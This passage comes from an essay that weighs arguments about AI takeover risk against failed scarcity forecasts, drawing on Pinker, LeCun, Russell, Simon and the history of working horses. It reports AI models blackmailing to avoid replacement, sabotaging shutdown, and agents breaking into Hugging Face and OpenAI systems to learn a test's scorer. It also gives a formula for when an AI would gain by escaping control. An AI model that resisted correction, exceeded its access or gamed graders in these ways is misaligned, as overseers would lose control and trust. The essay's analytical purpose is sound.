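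Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of incident involving current systems as support for their view. These include a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, models that cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. They say such incidents are what one would expect if AI systems had strange drives of their own. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans also blackmail and cheat, and that AI systems rarely behave this way. One reader objected that a superintelligent person with selfish desires would be dangerous too.

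Anyone who counts the incidents as evidence for the theory of strange drives must also accept that their absence would have been evidence against it. Suppose the chance of seeing such incidents by now is 80 per cent if that theory is true and 40 per cent if AI is easy to make friendly. Seeing them doubles the odds in favour of strange drives. Seeing none would have divided those odds by three, because the chances of seeing none are 20 and 60 per cent.

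The warnings would therefore lose credibility if AI systems became much better at long, difficult plans but took real opportunities to deceive people or gain resources less and less often, even when they had no reason to think anyone was watching. They would gain credibility if such behaviour became more common as systems improved. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 supports the warnings, because it was a serious attack that nobody had ordered. But the agents were largely trying to understand how a test would grade them, which also fits Barnett and colleagues' view that the most likely dangers are larger versions of faults that engineers already know.

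## Does the difference in agency make AI safer or more dangerous?

The farmers and governments who fought hunger in the 1970s had no opponent planning against them. People in a growing population do plan, but mostly for their own families, and they have an urge to survive and reproduce because evolution favoured ancestors who had one. An advanced AI system might plan very well, but it would not necessarily have this urge. Sceptics emphasise that AI may lack the urge and conclude that it is safer than the comparison with Malthus suggests, while people who warn about AI emphasise its planning and conclude that it is more dangerous.

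### The drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the sceptics' case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, humans are intelligent and often want to dominate one another because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both traits. He joked that women were an advanced form of intelligence that had evolved without this defect. Engineers who build a machine to solve problems, he argued, have no reason to add a desire to dominate. In a later debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which readers discuss in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

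Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. They argued that social animals evolved this drive because high rank brought food and mates, whereas AI never had to compete for either. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and, he says, have no wish to dominate. He adds that the most intelligent people rarely seek political power.

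These examples show that intelligence and the desire for power do not always occur together. Hens are not very clever, but they have a pecking order. Intelligence alone is therefore no reason to expect an AI to want power, and the best-known writers on AI risk do not claim that it is. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, like Pinker's argument, separates goals from intelligence. Pinker infers that a clever machine need not want to rule people, whereas Bostrom infers that it need not care about them.

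### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

Pinker's criticism of AI safety concerns in *Enlightenment Now* puzzled some of his admirers. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) could not see how a small number of people working on AI safety could do serious harm. By September 2026, the debate had reached a much larger public. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes an online panic set off by Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction.

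On 20 September, Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. The podcaster Liron Shapira gives the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He maintained that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which a paperclip machine uses human bodies as raw material. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he thinks such stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Alexander replied in an open letter that he agreed debates are a poor way to find the truth, but had wanted to confront Pinker with his own words.

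Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* in November. The essay opens with the deadly ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write, as an example of what Pinker doubts. In that passage, the AI builds factories and solar panels around the remaining people for about three months, then kills them when it finds them "too much of an impediment". It shows no lust for domination. Its motive is the one that people who warn about AI have described since Omohundro, and an argument about the evolution of dominance does not address it. A reader may still find the story far-fetched for other reasons, such as how quickly the AI becomes powerful.

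### A goal without an urge

The usual reply to Pinker and LeCun is instrumental convergence. Clark writes in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that it requires no consciousness or desire to dominate, "only competence aimed at a goal".

In a 2019 exchange on Facebook, Stuart Russell gave LeCun the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Somebody might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If the robot calculates the best plan, it presses the button, however small the risk of being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

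LeCun replied that the robot would have no further reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also said designers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add new safeguards when it misbehaved. He has often compared such safeguards to the laws that restrain people and companies.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and somebody has a 1 per cent chance of switching it off. Pressing a button that prevents this gains the robot 0.01 on average, so a penalty of 0.02 is enough to deter it from pressing the button. But if locking the door gave the same benefit and the designers had not anticipated that, the robot would lock the door. They could add a second penalty afterwards if the robot let them. A robot that foresaw the change would have a reason to avoid it, because it would deliver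 slightly less coffee under the new rules.

LeCun's answer therefore works for machines with short tasks and machines too weak to resist correction, which include nearly everything engineers have built so far. It is less reassuring about a capable system with a goal that never ends. Russell's example is also limited, because it gives the robot a single goal and a button that works perfectly. A robot whose goals included the welfare of the person in its way would not need a special rule about buttons. IT之家 notes that the paperclip story likewise assumes a system that obsessively pursues one goal.

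### What restrains a population, and what would restrain a planner

When a bad harvest doubles the price of bread, poor households buy less because they run out of money, and some couples postpone marriage. No single household is large enough to bring the price back down. Total demand falls even if nobody understands why bread is expensive and no official enforces the cut.

Prices limit an AI that plans ahead too, as long as it pays them. With a million dollars, it can buy a hundred computers at 10,000 dollars each, or fifty if the price doubles. But if it expected the increase, it might have bought the computers earlier, signed a long contract or learned to manage with fewer. If it was willing to break rules, it might use somebody else's computers without permission.

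People also hoard, smuggle and steal, and governments short of land have gone to war for it, so the difference in agency is partly one of degree. A million couples cannot easily act together against the price of grain, because their interests differ and each couple knows little about what the others are doing, but a million AI copies with the same goal might be able to coordinate.

A planner that breaks rules has to reckon with people who might stop it. Suppose people interrupt an AI's work with probability p if it cooperates. If it tries to escape their control, it succeeds and completes its work with probability q, and otherwise it achieves nothing. If it cares only about completing the work, it does better by trying to escape when

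q > 1 − p

Resisting is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of escaping is above 90 per cent when people would interrupt one job in ten, but just over 10 per cent is enough when they would interrupt nine in ten. More frequent correction therefore gives such an AI more reason to resist, unless people also make escape very unlikely. Food shortages do not have this weakness as a check, because a population cannot prevent a bad harvest by foreseeing it.

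Pinker also sees the machines' dependence on chips and electricity that people produce as a restraint. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that grades both men's essays in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of the supply themselves.

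Pinker has a good point about the present, because an AI that killed the workers who run its power stations would soon stop working, and a competent planner would know this. But such a planner would also know to wait until it no longer needed the workers. A starving population cannot postpone its need for food, whereas the AI in *AI 2027* behaves well until it has its own factories. An AI's dependence on workers protects people until machines can run mines, chip factories and power stations without them. Companies have a reason to shorten that period, since automation saves wages.

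### Means that nobody asked for

Whether real systems behave like Russell's robot is partly a matter of evidence, and not everyone finds the evidence alarming. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview by Mounk, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan says the danger of extinction is made up, comes mainly from science fiction, and belongs in the same class as an alien invasion. Mounk raises the awkward possibility that models learn from science fiction too. AI systems are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, including stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model has no ancestors that competed for food or mates, but it could pick up something like a survival instinct by imitating the writing of humans, whose ancestors did.

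The results of Anthropic's experiment *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) are hard to explain by goals alone. Anthropic gave sixteen models from several developers control of the email at a fictional firm. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. When the firm's plans conflicted with the goal Anthropic had given the model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. When there was neither a conflict nor a threat of replacement, the models almost never did. In another version, some models still resorted to blackmail even though the firm was happy with their goal and planned to replace them with a newer model that shared it.

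An agent that cared only about its goal would have little reason to resist a successor with the same goal. The result therefore fits imitation of human behaviour better than Russell's reasoning. It also weakens Pinker's assurance that a machine will lack human drives because it did not evolve. However, Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

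Shutdown tests are similarly ambiguous. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), it reported that several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to complete the problems, in up to 97 per cent of runs under some conditions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated an earlier version of the test. When they told the models plainly that the shutdown mattered more than the maths, the resistance disappeared. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction took priority. Palisade found that some models interfered even when told not to, so confusion may not fully explain the resistance.

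The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 targeted a real company. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in a cybersecurity test isolated from one another. According to METR's investigation, published in August, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Singal adds in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

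Mounk describes the agents as looking online for solutions to their problems, but METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand the test's scorer, not to steal the answers. Understanding the scorer would help with almost any test, and the agents gained that knowledge without being asked, to the detriment of an outside company. The incident is therefore much better evidence for Omohundro's claim than a thought experiment about coffee. It also shows that copies of a system can cooperate on a scale that human conspirators would find difficult.

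It provides much weaker evidence that the agents had lasting goals. A student who breaks into an office to read the marking scheme may want nothing more once the exam is over, and the agents may likewise have had no interest in the scorer after the test. Or they may have acquired a general habit of investigating whatever grades them, because training rewards models that satisfy graders. Such a habit would carry over from one test to the next without amounting to a plan for the future.

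To show that an agent has a lasting goal, researchers would need to see it give up points in one task to gain access or computing power that it could use in another, or keep what it had seized after scoring ended. This matters for the comparison with Malthus, because a demand for resources that ends with each test does not grow until it exhausts the supply. A break-in can still harm its victim even if the agent has no lasting goal.

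### Is the company the one that wants the resources?

IT之家 reports that Pinker admits he underestimated both how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He finds it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race come from the community that warned about the danger. The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he recommends careful engineering under independent oversight.

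A company has some of the features that today's AI agents may lack. It keeps seeking revenue after a project ends, plans years ahead, and outlasts any of its employees. It can also lobby to change rules that stand in its way. Its managers and investors have all the drives that Pinker and LeCun attribute to evolution. Even if they are right that only evolved creatures want to dominate, an obedient AI is still dangerous when the person it obeys wants to dominate.

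Suppose a company asks an AI system to find electricity for a new data centre. The system recommends a contract for most of a region's spare supply, the company signs it, and household bills rise. Residents lose the electricity even though the system did not want it. One way to tell who the agent is in such a case would be to replace the AI with a different one. If the company kept buying up electricity, then the company was the agent that wanted it.

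The Hugging Face attack is a mixed case, because OpenAI supplied the aim and the agents found the means. OpenAI chose the test and wanted to measure what its agents could do, but it did not want them to attack another company. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses a later incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He argues that the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories make it worse by fixating on a coming machine god. Poor security explains why an agent can get out but not why it would try, so a company that fixed its security could still have reason to worry about its agents.

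Resources could also pass from people to machines even if no company is ambitious. In a market, each firm may automate only because its rivals do, and nobody decides how much is automated overall. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and businesses have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay by a member of Kulveit's group published by Imagining the Digital Future, considers it more likely than not that humanity will lose all power and die out, either suddenly through a rogue AI or step by step in this way. That estimate is a personal judgement. The gradual route avoids Pinker's objection, though, because it requires neither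 a drive to dominate nor a machine with plans of its own.

The gradual route is also the closest to Malthus's account, in which couples did not intend to make labour cheap. Unlike those couples, the leading AI companies are few and well known. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that it presents technical progress as almost a law of nature. If companies are the agents, progress is a series of decisions that they could make differently. Singal notes that safety concerns led OpenAI to decide in September not to release its latest model.

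Governments can also put pressure on companies. In the same month, the heads of several AI companies promised at the White House to police themselves, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The journalist Robert Wright, on a podcast with Shapira, guessed that the investigation would probably come to nothing. Even a serious investigation would restrain an AI system only through the company that runs it, so it would work only while the company can control the system.

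## Does more intelligence relieve scarcity or win the contest for resources?

Julian Simon, who won the bet with Ehrlich over metal prices, gave a general reason in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) to expect forecasts of scarcity to fail. When something runs short, its price rises, which rewards anybody who finds more of it, manages with less or replaces it. England's shortage of firewood, for example, drove people to burn coal. Simon thought people usually ended up better off than if the shortage had never happened. He considered human ingenuity the ultimate resource and thought a larger population had more of it.

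Kremer's model also links a larger population to more inventions, but in that model the extra food feeds extra people until income falls back to subsistence. Simon expected living standards to keep rising. He died in 1998 and was writing about people, but his reasoning extends easily to machines:

1. Ingenuity relieves scarcity.
2. Advanced AI would add a great deal of ingenuity.
3. Therefore advanced AI would relieve scarcity.

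The history of food supports the first premise. McKenzie notes in an essay for Pessimists Archive that agricultural efficiency tripled while the world's population doubled. Many people who fear AI accept the second premise. Alexander Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that AI could soon contribute more to progress than anything else in nearly every field, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In the same post, he warned that people might lose control of it. He can consistently believe both because the argument leaves open whose scarcity the AI would relieve.

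### The hidden premise

Simon thought that people who used their imagination for their own benefit would inevitably benefit everybody else too. A plant breeder who wants to get rich has to sell seed to farmers, who have to sell food to families. But this works only if the inventor needs customers and cannot take what they have. The abundance argument therefore rests on the unstated premise that whoever has the ingenuity shares the interests of the people who need the resources, or at least depends on them.

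Suppose a hundred families each rent one acre. An acre yields two tonnes of grain a year, the rent is half a tonne, and a family needs one tonne to live. Then somebody invents a method that doubles the yield. If every family learns it and rents stay the same, each family keeps 3.5 tonnes instead of 1.5.

Now suppose only one company can use the method. Its machines cost half a tonne per acre to run, and it turns the grain into fuel for its computers. It can pay up to 3.5 tonnes in rent. A family that still harvests two tonnes and eats one can pay no more than one, so the landlords rent all the land to the company.

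| Tonnes of grain | Before the invention | Families have the method | Only the company has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harvest | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Most a family can pay for an acre | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Most the company can pay for an acre | – | – | 3.5 |
| Left for each family after rent | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The invention doubles output in both cases, but in the second the families starve unless they find another income, even though the company has broken no law.

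If the families owned their acres, they could gain by renting them out, as landowners do when AI copies drive wages down. A rent of 2.5 tonnes, for instance, would be more than they could harvest themselves. The optimistic argument is much stronger if people own something the rival needs and the rival respects their ownership, but people who fear an AI takeover doubt that an AI would respect it.

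The rival could also be human, as Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026). When people complain that AI systems depart from human objectives, he asks which humans they mean, since AI leaders' interests are rather different from those of American workers or people in the developing world. He sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models would escape control.

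Acemoglu also gives a reason to qualify the second premise. Companies train their models to score well on narrow measures, such as user approval or completed tasks, and he thinks this may teach the models to cheat and flatter. In the recent security breaches, OpenAI's agents used their ingenuity to attack outside systems rather than to relieve a shortage. They reportedly acknowledged that the attacks were "outside intended scope", but carried on because their task was impossible and their peers were doing it.

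Simon's followers could reply that a clever rival would find substitutes too. A company that learned to run its computers on desert sunlight would no longer need the families' farmland. This reply is good if the company's goal can be fully met, but weak if the goal is open-ended. Ingenuity can even increase demand for a resource. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper power had more uses.

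### Is intelligence one quantity or many?

Both the abundance argument and the risk argument depend on the assumption that greater intelligence would achieve a great deal. Pinker doubts this, for reasons separate from his argument about the drive to dominate. In his letter to Alexander, he objected to treating intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to dull people, clever people and an all-knowing AI. He described an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He had said something similar about ChatGPT in the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), where he called it "an alien intelligence", capable of astonishing feats but not in the way the human mind is.

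The American political writer Richard Hanania suspects that long arguments about human IQ have primed people to put animals, humans and machines on a single scale. Wang may have been doing this when he warned in his post of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans, since there is no test that defines what that number would mean.

Alexander replied that he needs no such number. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and he sees no reason for improvement to stop just short of the human level. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that models at the time could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander correctly predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker guessed that they would not.

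Alexander also argues that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. He says that researchers have found a similar factor in rats, primates and across animal species, and that it may depend on little more than the number of neurons. He also says that work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto shows that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores.

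Suppose that models' scores on some benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that one factor explains 80 per cent of the variance. The factor is then a good guide to a model's abilities, but models with the same level of it can still differ widely, since their scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points (10 × √0.2).

Alexander accepts that today's AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects even their weakest abilities to surpass ours as they improve. He mocks the idea that it is meaningless to talk of AI surpassing us by citing *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that no machine can be larger than a person because size is not a single quantity. A snake may be many feet long and only a few inches tall, which makes it hard to compare with a person, but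 a cruise ship is clearly bigger than both.

This refutes the claim that nothing could be more intelligent than a person overall. It does not show how soon the weakest abilities will catch up, and it gives little evidence about abilities that benchmarks do not measure, such as running a country. If those abilities lag far behind, that weakens the risk argument more than the abundance argument, because a system that can design better crops but cannot manage a conspiracy could still relieve hunger. Acemoglu recommends building this kind of specialised system.

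### Facts that nobody can work out by thinking

Alexander's evidence about general factors does not refute the second half of Pinker's objection. No system, however intelligent, can deduce how a new drug affects the liver over ten years if nobody has collected the data.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has also worked on AI, accepts that science depends on many facts that somebody has to observe, sometimes over long periods, so even a large number of AIs smarter than Einstein might help surprisingly little. But he believes superhuman AI would remove many of today's bottlenecks, partly because robots could gather data faster and on a larger scale than people can. He expects new bottlenecks to appear after that.

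Suppose breeding a new variety of wheat takes two years of planning and eight years of field trials. An AI that planned instantly would save two years out of ten. If it ran a thousand trials side by side, it might find a much better variety, but the wheat would not ripen any sooner. An AI trying to gain power would face similar delays whenever its plan depended on a new machine or on people's reactions.

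Such delays may hold back abundance more than they protect people, because a crop that feeds a country has to be safe and reliable, while a weapon only has to work once. Nielsen fears that science will eventually discover what he calls recipes for ruin, simple and cheap methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Researchers have discovered some dangerous knowledge by accident, as when they made mousepox much deadlier to mice. No recipe for ruin is known today, and Nielsen admits that his expectation rests largely on intuition.

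He suspects that many economists find extinction warnings unconvincing because they have little sense of how much undiscovered potential the physical world holds, just as physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity. Simon was an economist, but his argument relies heavily on this potential, because shortages end only if nature contains substitutes that people have not yet found. Anyone who expects people to keep discovering useful things in nature has little reason to be confident that they will never discover a recipe for ruin.

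### Diminishing returns

Hanania's *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, from early 2023, gave a more general reason to doubt the power of intelligence. Some problems are so easy that extra intelligence is useless. Once you understand that 5 × 5 is 25, becoming cleverer does not help you understand it better. Other problems are too hard, and no amount of intelligence would persuade Xi Jinping to resign and play football for the Kansas City Chiefs. Hanania thinks that somebody with an IQ of 120 would give more sensible advice than somebody with an IQ of 80 on how America could bring democracy to China, but he is not sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. He believes that most problems are either too easy or too hard for more intelligence to matter, and that we notice the few in between because they separate clever people from the rest.

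Hanania argues that taking over the world is one of the hard problems because a society's complexity grows faster than its population. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of three has 3 relationships and a group of six has 15. An AI could proceed in small steps, first outwitting the engineers who might switch it off, then taking over its company. But each step would be harder than the last and would give people and other AI systems more time to respond. A very intelligent paperclip machine might therefore conclude that its best option was to make its company more efficient. Hanania called himself a complete novice on AI and said he had little confidence in the argument.

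A reader replied that Hanania was imagining an AI that behaved like a scheming politician, when it might instead make scientific discoveries that let it overpower people, for example with a deadly disease. This answers the example about Xi, because an AI that could take land or energy by force would not need to persuade anyone. Hanania's argument requires every route to power to be too hard. But the reader assumes the discoveries would come quickly, which Pinker and Hanania dispute.

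Since 2023, AI has done much better at some of the problems that Hanania reserved for geniuses. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, recalls that OpenAI went in three years from saying its models were good at grade-school maths to announcing that they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mukunda still argues that learning gets harder the more you know, which could be true even with such rapid progress. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a mathematician can check a proof without doing an experiment.

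Economists and AI researchers are having a similar argument about AI research itself, which Smith summarises in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each additional unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and they conclude that new ideas are probably becoming harder to find. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, which are not public, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. Both can be true, because progress can speed up while becoming more expensive if somebody keeps paying for it.

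Diminishing returns would weaken the optimists' case too. McKenzie, who trusts innovation to overcome scarcity, also criticises Yudkowsky for assuming that intelligence has no diminishing returns. McKenzie could reply that progress comes from many people trying many things, not from one mind growing ever cleverer. But companies can run many copies of an AI, so this defence is weak if those copies pursue other goals. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) concludes that neither doomers nor utopians will be right if AI is close to the limit of what larger models can do.

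A contest is different because the winner only needs to be ahead. A runner who trains twice as hard may become just 1 per cent faster and still win every race. Similarly, the company in the farming example can take over the land by offering the landlords slightly more than the families can, even without an enormous harvest.

### Corporations as superintelligences

Hanson, like Grace, compares AI with corporations. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he told Hanania that corporations are already superintelligences of a sort and can improve themselves, but only slowly. He also observed that a fund that bought shares in the smartest companies would earn no more than other funds. He took this as a sign that investors had already put money into intelligence until more of it was no better than any other investment.

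The evidence from shares is weaker than it sounds, because equal returns are compatible with cleverness being very valuable. Suppose a clever company earns 20 million dollars a year and costs 200 million to buy, while a dull one earns 10 million and costs 100 million. Both give investors 10 per cent, even though the clever company earns twice as much, because investors have noticed which company is clever and pay more for it.

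Hanson's better argument is that a million equally capable AI systems would limit one another, so none could do whatever it liked. This would help prevent any one system from seizing everything, but it would not necessarily help people keep their land, since all the systems could bid for it.

### The chess comparison

Yudkowsky has compared people fighting a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human. Chess players have a precise way to express such a gap. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the expected score of the stronger player, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half, is

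1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. A player can therefore be far from perfect and still win almost every game.

McKenzie calls chess a terrible metaphor for the real world because it is bounded, symmetric and easy to simulate. A program can become superhuman at chess by playing millions of games against itself because, as Hanania puts it, "the simulation and the game are the exact same thing". An AI practising to take over the world would need a model of the world, and would have to test that model on the real world to find out whether it was accurate.

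The chess comparison is reasonable for cyberattacks but poor for politics. A copy of a computer program behaves very much like the original, so an AI can practise breaking into it thousands of times without anybody noticing, but it has no comparable copy of a parliament or an army. One of McKenzie's readers adds that chess programs surpassed people decades before anybody had a general AI because chess was easier to simulate. That explains why general AI came later, but it does not show that AI cannot solve messier problems.

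A better reason to be sceptical is that chess players start with the same pieces, whereas people would start a conflict with AI in control of nearly all the world's land, power stations and weapons. Even a strong chess player can lose to a much weaker one who starts with an extra queen. Other differences favour the AI. Chess players take turns, but a system that thinks faster than people could act many times before they responded, and it could pay or persuade some of them to change sides.

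The rules of a game can also limit how much intelligence helps. Nielsen leaves noughts and crosses out of his definition of superintelligence because people already play it about as well as possible. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, asks whether superintelligence in general might be bounded more mildly, as in chess, where people can follow the games of the superhuman program AlphaZero even if its style is alien. He thinks the answer depends on the domain. But people who can follow AlphaZero's moves still lose to it, so they would need more than understanding to defend themselves.

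### How much superiority, and how much abundance

To seize resources by force, an AI would need a large enough lead in the fields that decided the conflict to make up for people's head start, and a way to keep its own machines running afterwards. It would not need the omniscience that Pinker attacks. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, names hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as areas where AI systems might have an advantage. He thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster.

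A large number of AIs could make up for some of this superiority. McKenzie's reader guesses that a billion copies of an AI as clever as Einstein, all working together flawlessly, would be enough to destroy the world. If so, diminishing returns above the level of a human genius would be no protection. But flawless cooperation among a billion agents is hard to achieve, and the copies would still have to obtain factories if they had none.

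An AI that paid for its resources might outbid people without being more productive than they are. Suppose the company's machines harvest only 1.6 tonnes from an acre, less than the two tonnes a family can manage. After half a tonne in running costs, the company can still pay 1.1 tonnes in rent, while the families can pay only one. The company wins the land because a machine needs less than a family does. The total harvest then falls from 200 tonnes to 160, so AI makes food scarcer while the landlords grow richer.

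How much abundance people would need depends on how much they kept. If AI made each acre G times as productive, and people kept a share k of their land and could use the new methods on it, they would produce k × G times as much as before. They gain if

k × G > 1

If AI doubles yields, people have to keep more than half of their land to be better off. If it multiplies yields a hundredfold, they could lose almost 99 per cent of their land and be no worse off. But if only the rival can use the new methods, G, the factor by which yields increase, stays at 1 for everybody else, and any loss of land makes them poorer. G also can't rise forever for food, because a person needs about 100 watts of food energy however good farming methods become.

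An optimist who expects modest gains from AI has to show that people would keep most of what they have. An optimist who expects hundredfold gains can allow for much larger losses, but has to explain why a system capable of such gains would leave people even 1 per cent.

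## Horses, extinct species and conquered peoples as precedents

People who warn about AI cite working horses, extinct species and conquered peoples as precedents, rather than failed famine forecasts. All three lost land, food or livelihoods to a more capable competitor. These cases prove that such losses can happen. Whether they also show that humans are likely to lose out to AI in a similar way depends on how closely AI resembles the tractor, the invading species or the conqueror.

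### The working horse

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important on farms before tractors replaced them entirely. In a passage that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, he reasoned that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions.

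Gregory Clark approaches the comparison through the history of horses, in a passage of *A Farewell to Alms* that appears in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. England had more working horses in 1901 than ever before, long after the Industrial Revolution, but the internal combustion engine then displaced them. Clark says there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that wage "did not pay for their feed". Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* shows a slower decline for farm horses alone. For the United States, the best account is Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*.

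| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All working horses, England | 3.25 million (1901) | Under 2 million (1924) |
| Horses used for agriculture, Great Britain | 1.09 million (1901) | 0.78 million (1931) |
| Horses and mules on farms, United States | 26.7 million (1918) | Under 3 million (1960) |
| Horses off farms, United States | 3.45 million (1910) | 0.38 million (1925) |

American horses also lost the land that fed them. In 1915, horses and mules ate the crops from about 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers used the rest mainly to feed people. Much of their pasture went to cattle. Farmers stopped growing feed for animals they no longer needed, which required no hostility toward horses.

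People had been wrongly predicting the end of the horse for a long time before the internal combustion engine. In *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the economist Tim H describes several of these mistakes. A horse can pull about fifty times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, so some observers of the eighteenth-century canals expected transport to need far fewer horses, but cheaper transport increased the amount of cargo. In 1831 the owner of a coach service predicted "annihilation" by the railway, and he was right about his own business, as daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from twenty-nine to one in about three years. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

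The railway replaced horses at one task and created work for them at others, but motor vehicles eventually replaced them at nearly all tasks. Someone in 1900 who trusted the record of failed forecasts would have expected horses to remain in use after motor vehicles arrived, as they had after the railway. This is a good reason not to rely on such a record when a new machine can do much more than earlier ones, though it does not show that AI is such a machine.

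### Why cheap feed and comparative advantage did not save it

Tim H also explains why comparative advantage did not protect horses. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. Each acre ploughed means five fewer ton-miles hauled if the horse does it and ten fewer if the tractor does, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul ten more ton-miles, which adds 50 cents to the farmer's income at 5 cents a ton-mile. If the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

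Tractors made feed cheaper, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but horses still lost their work. Feed was only part of the expense of keeping a horse, which also needed a stable, a vet and somebody's time. Olmstead and Rhode cite official estimates that by 1944 American farmers were spending 760 million fewer hours a year looking after draft animals than around 1920. Similarly, cheap food would not be enough to keep people in work if housing, equipment or supervision stayed expensive.

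One of Tim H's readers suggested that horses also became less productive, because cities rebuilt their roads for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse. Similarly, a person whose job is mostly talking to colleagues might get less done if AI copies replaced 99 per cent of those colleagues, even if the person remained just as able.

### People are not horses

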